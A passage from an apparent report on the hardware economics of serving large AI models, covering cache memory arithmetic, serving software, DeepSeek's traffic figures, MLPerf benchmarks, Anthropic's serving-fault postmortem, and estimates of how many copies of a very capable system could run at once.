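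In long conversations, reading the cache can become the main cost. Mistral Large 2 has a 36-gigabyte cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens and 244 gigabytes of weights, so chips serving seven such conversations at once read more cache than weights. Erdil calculates that with H100s rented at $2 an hour, reading the caches alone would cost about $6 per million tokens written, and a larger batch wouldn't reduce that cost.

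### A worked example

Suppose a future system has 2 trillion weights at one byte each, uses 100 billion of them for every token and stores 50 kilobytes per token in its cache. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, then needs 5 gigabytes. Nvidia's product page gives the GB200 rack 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, which matches the datasheet's 186 gigabytes for each of the 72 GPUs. The rest is arithmetic:

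- Memory left for caches: 13.4 TB − 2 TB = 11.4 TB
- Conversations: 11.4 TB ÷ 5 GB = 2,280
- Time per step: (2 TB + 11.4 TB) ÷ 576 TB/s = 23.3 milliseconds
- Speed of each conversation: 1 ÷ 0.0233 s ≈ 43 tokens per second
- Output of the rack: 2,280 × 43 ≈ 98,000 tokens per second

Each user would get roughly 30 words a second, much faster than people read. The arithmetic on the weights takes 200 billion operations per token, so it uses about 20 petaflops, or 5.4 percent of the rack's peak.

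A developer that served fewer people at once could give each of them faster answers:

| Conversations | Time per step | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 ms | 675 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 4.3 ms | 230 | 23,000 |
| 500 | 7.8 ms | 128 | 64,000 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 ms | 82 | 82,000 |
| 2,280 | 23.3 ms | 43 | 98,000 |

Cutting the number of conversations from 2,280 to 500 triples the speed of each but reduces the rack's total output by about a third. Cutting it to 10 instead would reduce total output by 93 percent. A developer short of chips would therefore have good reason to run its racks nearly full and charge a lot for fast answers.

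Nvidia's newer GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of memory but the same bandwidth, so the extra memory would raise its output by only 6 percent. The rack could hold 3,600 of these conversations, but each step would take 35 milliseconds and each user would get 29 tokens a second.

The 5.4 percent figure leaves out two kinds of arithmetic. The first is prefill, the reading of new prompts, which serving software can run on the idle circuits while the memory is busy with decode. If users sent eight new tokens for every one the model wrote, the arithmetic on the weights would be nine times as large, or about 49 percent of the peak. Epoch AI assumes this ratio for ordinary use of Kimi K2.6, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and finds that arithmetic becomes the limit at around 870 conversations per rack. With 25,000-token prompts, that number falls to 130.

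Attention also needs arithmetic, and a lot of it when the cache is compressed. If 128 heads all used the same stored numbers, each number would take part in 512 operations for every token written. At one byte per number, the example's decode would then need about 75 percent of the rack's peak arithmetic rate. Erdil finds that models like DeepSeek-V3 can reach their arithmetic limit at only 10,000 tokens of context. The usual rule that bandwidth limits decode is therefore less reliable for the newest designs, and a developer that compressed its cache to save memory could run short of arithmetic.

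### How far real machines fall short

A real rack would fall short of the 98,000 tokens a second calculated in this example. To estimate the shortfall, Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

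With those corrections, a full step in the example takes about 83 milliseconds, and each of the 2,280 users gets 12 tokens a second. The rack's total output falls to about 28,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable. At that speed, the rack could handle only about 410 conversations at once and would generate about 14,500 tokens a second in total, roughly a seventh of the ideal figure.

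This correction is rough, because the fastest of those test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, and the 30 percent also includes the effect of the time chips spend exchanging data. But Google's results from 2022 are consistent with it. With PaLM's weights stored at one byte each, 64 TPUs could in theory read all 540 gigabytes in 7 milliseconds, while the fastest step that Pope and colleagues measured took 28.5 milliseconds.

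Small models can fall just as short for another reason. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user. An H100 reached only 27 percent of its rated bandwidth because the ordinary processor that sends it work wasn't fast enough. The L4, a much slower GPU, reached 81 percent. Dividing the ideal speed by three or four seems reasonable for a first estimate of a large system.

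### Longer conversations and larger models

If the conversations in the example were ten times longer, at a million tokens each, every cache would be 50 gigabytes and the rack would hold 228 of them. A step with the memory full would still take 23.3 milliseconds, because the chips would still read all of the memory once. Each user would get the same 43 tokens a second, but the rack's total output would fall to 9,800 tokens a second. A user who gave the system an entire code base would take up as much cache memory as ten users who each gave it a novel.

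In conventional attention, prefill compares each token of the prompt with all the earlier ones, so a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as much attention arithmetic. Sliding-window attention, which OpenAI used in its open-weight gpt-oss models, reduces this work by comparing each token with only a fixed number of recent ones. Epoch AI found that response times for Claude Sonnet and Opus curved upward much less with prompt length than those of the GPT models it tested, which suggests that Anthropic has also cut back on these comparisons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the Claude 5 models a million tokens of context by default.

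A model ten times larger, with 20 trillion weights, wouldn't fit in one rack. Two racks would hold it, with 6.8 terabytes left for caches. If each conversation still needed 5 gigabytes, that would be enough for 1,360 conversations, and each rack would generate about 29,000 tokens a second, less than a third of the rate with the smaller model. Storing each weight in half a byte, as Kimi K2.6 does, would let the model fit in one rack, with the same output per rack.

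Ten racks could eliminate the loss. They would have 114 terabytes for caches, enough for 22,800 conversations, so each rack would again write 98,000 tokens a second. However, ten times as many active weights would raise the arithmetic on them from 5.4 to 54 percent of the peak, leaving little for prefill or attention. The racks would also have to exchange data over a network slower than the links inside each one. A larger model would probably also need a larger cache for each conversation, and if that cache grew tenfold too, each rack would write 9,800 tokens a second. A very large system could therefore cost anywhere from slightly more to ten times more to serve, depending mostly on its cache.

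### The fastest answer for one user

If the rack in the example served only one conversation, it would read just 100 gigabytes of weights and a 5-gigabyte cache from memory for each token. Bandwidth alone would allow about 5,500 tokens a second, but the real speed would be much lower because 72 chips working on one token have to keep exchanging partial results.

Erdil assumes four exchanges in each layer of the network, so a model with 100 layers would need 400 exchanges per token. At 10 microseconds each, they would take 4 milliseconds, and the user would get about 240 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language summary of Erdil's paper, notes that one common communication protocol takes 30 microseconds on an H100 server even to exchange a single byte. If each exchange took that long, the user would get about 80 tokens a second.

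Adding chips eventually makes the answer slower. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, as chips are added, each exchange of results between them takes longer, but reading the weights takes less time. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, runs fastest on about 26 H100s. They spend 2.6 milliseconds per token exchanging results and 1.6 reading weights, which gives 234 tokens a second. With 52 H100s, the reading time would halve, but the exchanges would take 4 milliseconds and the speed would fall to about 209 tokens a second.

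Groq makes chips for serving AI models. They have up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 24 times that of an H100, but in the data Erdil used, Groq's service was usually only two or three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia hardware. If bandwidth were the main limit on speed, the gap should have been far larger.

For models that use all their weights for every token, Erdil's equations imply that top speed falls with the square root of the model's size. Google's measurements for three sizes of PaLM fit this well. The best times per token were 4 milliseconds with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger models. A model ten times larger would run at about a third of the speed, provided its developer used enough chips.

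Developers can avoid part of the delay with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then replaces that token. Erdil describes a rule for accepting tokens that makes the output statistically identical to what the large model would produce alone. If the large model accepts each token with 80 percent probability, a four-token draft yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 3 tokens per pass on average. After allowing for drafting time, Erdil expects speed to roughly double at the same cost in realistic cases.

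Estimates of the limit on decode speed vary widely. *LIMINAL* (2025) puts it at about 750 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 405B with current memory technology. Memory with four times the bandwidth could raise that to between 1,500 and 2,800. Erdil's estimate for the same model on H100s is 122, even with speculative decoding. The hardware differs, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about communication delay. Engineers could reduce that delay a good deal, since light crosses a rack in a few billionths of a second.

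These speeds matter more if a system is superintelligent only when it reasons at length. A million-token chain of thought would take six and a half hours at 43 tokens a second and about 70 minutes at 240. A rack could run 2,280 attempts at one problem in parallel in the time that one attempt takes on a full rack, though they would displace 2,280 other conversations. A developer could therefore apply a lot of computing to an important question quickly if the work split into independent attempts, but not if each step depended on the last.

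### Uneven demand, failures and new designs

The calculation assumes that the rack is always full, but it may be partly empty at night if many users live in the same few time zones. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) argues that a single cost per token is misleading because load varies, and cites an earlier test in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If the example rack had only 100 conversations at night, it would write 23,000 tokens a second, and each token would cost about four times as much as at full load. The developer would also need enough racks for the busiest hour, or users would have to wait.

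Chips fail during serving as well as training. If each GPU failed once in five years, a rack would lose one about every 25 days. A failure that wiped the memory could destroy up to 2,280 caches. Other racks would then have to reread the text, which would take the equivalent of at least two minutes of a whole rack's computation. This would inconvenience customers but do little to delay a launch.

Agents that use tools are harder to account for. An agent that starts a ten-minute software test writes nothing while it waits, but its cache still takes up 5 gigabytes. The rack's ordinary processors have 17 terabytes of slower memory, enough for 3,400 such caches, and the developer could move the cache there. Whether the rack could then serve many more agents depends on how long they wait and how often they resume, which the formulas don't cover.

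The largest uncertainty is the model's design. With the 2.9 megabytes per token that Pope and colleagues calculated for conventional attention, the example rack could hold about 40 conversations of 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,280 at 50 kilobytes per token. A 2022 forecast of how many people a future system could serve would have been far too low if it had assumed conventional attention. The developer of a superintelligent system might have an even better design, perhaps one that earlier AI systems helped to invent, or might have accepted one that is much more expensive to run in exchange for greater ability.

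The developer would know the number of weights, the size of the cache and the number of layers, and could calculate the limits on serving speed in an afternoon. Outsiders usually know none of these for closed models, so Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in.

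## Serving measured in benchmarks and operators' reports

A chip's specifications limit serving speed, and how close a developer gets to that limit depends largely on software. Serving software groups requests into batches, allocates memory for their caches and keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. Improving it can raise output on existing chips as much as buying the next generation would.

### How serving software fills the chips

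Early serving software started a batch of requests together and admitted no new ones until the longest answer was finished. Suppose nine of ten users want 100 tokens each and the tenth wants 1,000. The batch runs for 1,000 steps and could generate 10,000 tokens, but it generates only 1,900. Orca, a research system from 2022, checked the batch after every step, removed finished requests and put waiting ones in their places. Engineers now call this continuous batching.

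The next problem was wasted memory. Older systems stored each conversation's KV cache in one continuous block, and because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, they reserved enough memory for the longest one allowed. If the previous section's example rack reserved space for a million tokens for each 100,000-token conversation, it could hold only a tenth as many conversations.

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon et al., 2023) took the solution from operating systems. Its program, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens. It stores the blocks wherever there is space and keeps a table of their locations, so a conversation wastes at most part of its last block. On several models and workloads, vLLM had two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems, with no loss of accuracy.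 Those systems included Orca, so this gain came on top of that from continuous batching.

Scattered blocks take longer to read, however. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that vLLM's own attention code was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, a widely used alternative. Adding paging to FlashAttention-2 slowed it by up to 37 percent in prefill and up to 12 percent in decode. These are worst cases for attention alone, and the paper was promoting a rival method. The paper also notes that FlashAttention-3 didn't support paging when it was released, so operators who relied on paging couldn't use the fastest code at first.

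A third method runs prefill and decode on separate machines, as the research systems Splitwise and DistServe did in 2024. When both run on the same chips, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separate machines prevent this and let the operator choose different chips and batch sizes for each phase. But the prefill machine has to send the finished cache to the decode machine once per prompt, which takes 0.4 seconds for a 5-gigabyte cache over a 100-gigabit link.

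Operators can also keep old caches for reuse. If a thousand customers send prompts that start with the same ten pages of instructions, the chips need to process those pages only once. Operators can likewise store the cache from a user's earlier conversation on disk until the user returns. The saving depends on how often prompts repeat, so measurements from real traffic are much more informative than laboratory tests.

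The speedup from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, also depends on the text, because predictable text is easier to draft. The method is easy to abuse in a benchmark, since entrants could train the small model to guess the test answers unusually well. MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, permits speculative decoding in its interactive test of DeepSeek-R1, but MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, requires entrants to use DeepSeek's own drafting component with three drafting steps and forbids them to retrain it.

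By 2026 these methods were routine. Nvidia used vLLM for one of its MLPerf entries that September, and SemiAnalysis's benchmark covers vLLM and two competitors, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about their serving software, but they have the same hardware and the same reasons to use these methods.

### A day of traffic at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has given the most complete public account of a large service. It covers 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time, and all requests to its V3 and R1 models from the website, the app and the programming interface. The machines were servers, or nodes, with eight H800s each, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the traffic figures, and DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) the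 number of nodes:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Nodes in use | 278 at peak, 226.75 on average |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input found in stored caches | 342 billion (56.3 percent) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |
| Average context per output token | 4,989 tokens |
| Prefill rate per node | 73,700 tokens per second, including cache hits |
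| Decode rate per node | 14,800 tokens per second |

At these rates, the day's input would keep about 95 nodes busy around the clock and the output about 131, which adds up to almost exactly the reported average. Because of cache reuse, the chips had to process only 266 billion of the 608 billion input tokens. Without it, DeepSeek would have needed about 120 more nodes at the same processing speed, an increase of about half.

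When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of the nodes to research and training, then moved them back in the daytime. A company that can do this every day wouldn't need long to turn a training cluster into a serving fleet, at least if the model's software was ready.

DeepSeek priced the nodes at $2 per GPU per hour, or $87,072 for the day. It calculated that it would have earned $562,027 that day if every customer had paid the R1 price, for a theoretical profit equal to 545 percent of the cost. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists that price as $0.14 per million input tokens found in the cache and $0.55 per million other input tokens. The total implies a price of about $2.19 per million output tokens.

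Real income was much lower because the website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) explains. The cost figure covers GPU rental but not training or staff. The cost of serving is more useful than the margin. Decode alone cost about $0.30 per million tokens, close to the $0.26 that *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* gives for R1 on a cluster of 96 GPUs. The two figures may assume different hardware and prices, so some of the agreement could be coincidence.

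The gap between measurement and calculation is larger for speed. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all of its memory takes 24 milliseconds. Even if every chip had done that at every step, bandwidth would have allowed about 42 tokens a second for each user, but DeepSeek's users got half that.

Much of the missing time probably went into communication. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many nodes, which left more room for caches and allowed larger batches, but each token then had to travel to the chips that held its experts and back. DeepSeek hid part of the delay by computing while data was in transit. It also had to balance the load, because when too many tokens needed the same expert, every other chip waited for the chip that held it.

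Prefill fell short by more. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so processing the uncached input required about 2.4 petaflops per node, or 15 percent of the chips' 8-bit peak, compared with 65 percent in Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs. The 15 percent leaves out attention and averages over a whole day, including times when a node had little to do. An operator that promises quick answers has to keep spare capacity for bursts of requests, which a benchmark run at full load doesn't account for.

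Users also accepted slower answers than analysts tend to assume. Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest acceptable speed, but DeepSeek was extremely popular at 20 to 22. A developer with a much better system and too few chips could probably serve it at that speed or slower.

### The 2026 benchmarks

MLPerf measures the same model under different demands. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start and the system can process them in any order. In the server test, they arrive at random times and the system has to answer within a time limit. MLCommons (2026) published version 6.0 on April 1, and five of its eleven data-center tests were new or updated.

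Nvidia's entry for DeepSeek-R1 used four GB300 racks, with 288 GPUs in total. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*, the racks generated 2,494,310 tokens a second in the offline test and 1,555,110 in the server test. The server test's time limit reduced output by 38 percent. Nvidia lists 250,634 tokens a second for the interactive test, which has a stricter limit, but it may have used fewer GPUs for that test.

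DeepSeek's whole service averaged 1.94 million output tokens a second on about 1,800 GPUs. Nvidia's server result is five times as high per GPU. The newer chips in Nvidia's test have 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, which could account for about half of the difference. The rest probably comes from faster links, lower numerical precision and the benchmark's steady load. An estimate of a real service's output based on the MLPerf score alone would therefore probably be too high, perhaps by a factor of two.

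Version 6.1 followed on September 16 with the first results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next rack. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (electrikman.ru, 2026), from a small Russian site, reports Nvidia's claim of up to 2.5 times the GB300's output on DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL. These were preview results from a system not yet generally on sale. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that the new chips use 2,300 watts each, compared with 1,400 for the old ones. Per watt of chip power, the gains are therefore smaller, at about 1.5 and 2.3 times.

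The same Russian report cites an MLCommons figure that matters more for forecasts. The best DeepSeek-R1 server result per accelerator rose by a factor of 5.7 in one year, through new chips, lower precision and better software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that software alone improved performance by a factor of 2.7 on unchanged hardware, slightly more than the gain Nvidia claims from replacing the rack.

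Much larger numbers came from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that runs agents on programming and office tasks and checks that they finish them correctly. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, compares two results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model:

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
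| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |

Vera Rubin generated 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per chip. On DeepSeek-R1, however, it generated at most 2.5 times as many per chip, according to Nvidia's own figures.

The speed requirement is the likely explanation. The comparison counts only results with at least 50 tokens a second for each user, and the GB300 system met that with one request per chip, so it gained very little from batching. At 25 tokens a second it could presumably have served many more people, and the ratio would have been smaller. Nvidia has a stake in this comparison, and MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result when Nvidia published it. In August, Nvidia had claimed up to 30 times the output per megawatt from its own tests. A forecast that multiplied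 today's capacity by one of these ratios could be wrong by a factor of ten.

SemiAnalysis tries to avoid the problem by publishing the whole trade-off between speed per user and output per GPU. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark in October 2025, and the benchmark is now called InferenceX. The firm reruns the tests continually because serving software changes almost daily. It also reports the cost per million tokens and the output per megawatt. Vendors tend to choose the settings that suit them. The Decoder notes that in MLPerf, Nvidia, AMD and Intel entered different systems and each emphasized its best numbers. For example, AMD's largest system in MLPerf version 6.1 had 512 chips, so its total output can't be compared directly with that of a 72-chip rack.

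Some companies are also investing in systems that use different chips for different phases of serving. Gimlet Labs (2026), which sells software for mixing hardware in this way, claims that the whole industry is moving toward it. Nvidia now offers a platform called Groq 3 LPX alongside its GPUs. In December 2026, Nvidia reported that security companies had run their safety and security models on the platform up to 20 times faster than on existing systems. Nvidia didn't name those systems, and the result doesn't show how the platform would handle a frontier model with trillions of weights.

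### Getting a new model onto the machines

Before serving a new model to customers, engineers usually reduce the precision of its weights. Training commonly uses two bytes per weight, so a model with 2 trillion weights starts at 4 terabytes. It shrinks to 2 terabytes at one byte per weight and to 1 terabyte at half a byte. Half a byte can represent only 16 values, so the software gives each small group of weights its own scaling factor. The rounding can still make answers worse, so the developer has to test the smaller version again. DeepSeek avoided this conversion by serving its models at the precision it had used in training.

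Engineers then have to prepare the model for each type of chip. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip, and specialists write the most demanding parts by hand. Engineers also choose how to divide the model among chips, how large to make the batches and how many machines to assign to prefill. A new design may need new code for all of this.

That work can make serving much faster in the first weeks after a model's release. When DeepSeek released V4, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, SemiAnalysis measured its serving speed from the first day on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) advertises a hundredfold improvement in 26 days. The gain was probably that large because the software barely worked with the model on one type of chip at first, so it isn't typical. Still, a company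 that served an unfamiliar model on the first day could need many times more hardware than it would a month later.

A developer that keeps its weights private has more time. It can tune the software while testers examine the model. Much of the tuning is likely to be finished before training ends, because reinforcement learning requires the developer to generate huge amounts of text. For a superintelligent system, this work would delay release mainly if the design changed late or if the developer had to use a type of chip it hadn't trained on.

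Copying the weights to 1,389 racks, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would take about half an hour. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 160 seconds. If every rack that has the file passes it on to another, the number of copies doubles every 160 seconds.

Operators usually move traffic to a new version in steps. They send it a small share of requests, compare its errors and speed with the old version's, and then raise the share. If they notice a problem, they send the requests back to the old version. This works only while enough machines still have the old version loaded, so a gradual launch temporarily needs more hardware than either version would need alone.

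### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and wants customers to get the same quality from all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company failed to meet that goal for several weeks.

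On August 5, 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misdirected. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misdirected never exceeded 0.18 percent.

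On August 25, Anthropic also installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. Tokens that should have been very unlikely sometimes became likely, so the answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, or code could contain an obvious error. Engineers undid the change on September 2.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, the system finds the most probable candidates, which are spread over many chips. On TPUs, some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which candidate was the most probable, and that candidate was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second problem, in a fast method for finding the top candidates approximately,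 which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes.

The error could come and go depending on which operations ran just before it, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

To catch this kind of mistake, Anthropic ran benchmarks, and its engineers checked outputs by hand and released changes to small "canary" groups first. But Claude often recovered from an isolated error, so its test scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Because the three faults overlapped and looked different on each platform, the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Anthropic corrected the routing a month after the error began, and the correction reached the last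 cloud platform two weeks later.

Engineers could undo a change fairly quickly once they knew which one was at fault, but finding it was slow. A more capable model might make the search slower, because it would recover from more of its own errors. Testers may also examine a model on one type of chip while customers use it on another. Anthropic's account is about quality, but the classifiers that block dangerous requests are also models, and a similar fault could make one miss some of those requests. A developer worried about this could launch a superintelligent system on one type of chip and add the others later, though it would then have only part of its computing capacity at launch.

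### What agents change

An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call usually includes everything the agent has done so far. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 50 calls, with 2,000 new tokens between calls. By the last call, its context is 108,000 tokens. Without stored caches, the chips would read 2.95 million tokens over the whole run, 27 times as many. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

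Cache reuse therefore matters far more for agents than it did in DeepSeek's traffic, where the average context was under 5,000 tokens. But an operator may discard a waiting agent's cache to make room for another conversation's. If every conversation on the example rack lost its cache once every ten minutes, the rack would spend at least two of those ten minutes reprocessing the text.

WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) argues that operators misjudge their systems because a GPU looks fully busy even when it is reading the same text for the fifth time. WEKA sells storage for caches, so it profits if customers agree. Still, it sensibly proposes running each benchmark test for at least eight hours and counting only work that succeeds. A ten-minute test could end before the memory fills up and the rereading begins.

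Storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. The caches of a million paused agents, at 5 gigabytes each, would fill 5,000 terabytes, or about 170 large solid-state drives. But if many agents resumed at once, the links to the drives would become congested.

Long runs also complicate updates. A chat server can finish its current answers and load a new model within minutes, but an agent may be hours into a task. The new model can't use the agent's cache, because it was computed with the old weights. The operator can keep the old version running until the task ends, or have the new one reread everything and continue the work. An operator withdrawing the old version because it is dangerous may have to stop the task instead.

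Agents also need ordinary computers. An agent that writes software usually gets a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can run programs. A GB200 rack has 2,592 ordinary processor cores, and the rack's own work already occupies some of them. If each of 2,280 agents needed two cores, they would need 4,560 in total. Agents can share cores because most sandboxes are idle while the model writes, but a large service would still need many separate servers to run the sandboxes.

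The tools a model uses may be slower than the model itself. Nvidia claims that agents send up to 100 times as many queries as traditional software, which strains databases and programs built for human users. Nvidia made this claim while introducing a server for this market. If a superintelligent system could plan an analysis in seconds but then had to wait an hour for a customer's database, adding accelerators at the developer's end would not shorten the wait.

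## Estimates of how many copies could run at once

Outsiders' estimates of how many copies of a very capable system could run at once range from about a hundred thousand to several hundred million. A copy here means one running conversation or agent, so the example rack from the serving-speed calculations runs 2,280 copies. A developer that knows how many conversations one rack can hold can multiply that by its number of racks, but outsiders have to guess both numbers.

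### The common method

Most estimates start with a division:

copies at once = operations per second available ÷ operations per second for one copy

Analysts who want a number of workers usually compare tokens:

human-equivalent workers = tokens written per day ÷ tokens that match one human workday

A copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so one copy with human speed and skill does the work of about 4.2 people.

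Skill is harder to account for, because extra copies don't help with a task that the AI can't do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, converts a stock of computing into "digital worker" equivalents, but it separately tracks the share of tasks that AI can do at all.

### The main estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known estimates in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that a human-level system in about 2036 would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. Training would then use as much computing as running one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. The same amount of computing could run about 300 million copies for a year. A cluster that finished the training in four months could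 run about 950 million copies at once.

Karnofsky's assumption that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second is plausible today. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active weights could write 500 tokens a second. His total is so high because of the large training run he assumes. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

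*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the only one of these estimates that is explicitly about a superintelligent system. Dean made it for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He projected that the leading developer would have about 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2027 and would use 6 percent of its computing to run AI systems that do research. The share is small because he expected those systems to run short of computing for their experiments, to which he assigned another 35 percent. A developer might well choose to run fewer copies than its chips allow.

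Dean based his estimates on memory and bandwidth instead of operations. For a model with 10 trillion weights, he found that 1,000 of the specialized chips he expected by 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. For late 2027, he chose a point between such extremes, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, from a model that better algorithms had shrunk to 2 trillion weights. His summary instead gives about a million copies at 500 words a second, which would be about 2.6 times as much output.

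Even the lower of his two figures looks optimistic. If the model used all 2 trillion weights for each token, 600,000 copies would need about 10^21 operations a second, or half of the chips' 8-bit peak. For early 2027, he assumed 10 trillion weights, and by the same calculation the copies would need 1.7 times the peak. A model that used only some of its weights for each token would need fewer operations.

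Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* first estimates how many tokens OpenAI handles each day. It assumes that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to serve models in 2025, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. As a check, it multiplies an estimated 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and adds 25% for API use, which gives 20 trillion. Its final median estimate is 19 trillion.

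How many human workers those tokens could match is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match about 80 million people. But in tests by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

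Another common approach divides the available computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's serving chips would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is about 60 times larger, but the gap shrinks to about 20 times after adjusting for hours, because the 116,000 would run around the clock and Epoch AI's workers do eight hours a day. Epoch AI puts the gap at around 500 times, which is far more than these figures imply.

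Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* equates half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert labor, on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, 480,000 chips running all day would match 2.9 million workers. This is within Epoch AI's range, but Milkweed's rate also comes from timed technical tasks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), the main recalculation from that year, was published on the personal website 01.me. It estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, each generating 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month. One of its three methods works backward from the roughly $90 billion a year that AI services earn.

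To make the four estimates easier to compare, the last column gives each one as total output, calculated from its source's assumptions. The first row assumes 100 billion active weights.

| Source | Computing counted | One copy or worker | Result | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | A training run of 10^30 operations, spread over a year | 10^14 operations a second | About 300 million copies | 160 billion |
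| Dean | 6 percent of the leading developer's chips, late 2027 | 430 tokens a second | 600,000 copies | 258 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's serving chips, 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million workers | 220 million |
| 01.me | All AI services, early 2026 | 57.6 million tokens a month | 6.8 million workers | 149 million |

Dean's estimate of 600,000 copies and Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers imply nearly the same token output. The counts differ because Dean counted fast copies, while Epoch AI counted human workdays. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, Dean's copies would do the work of about 8 million people, without accounting for their greater skill.

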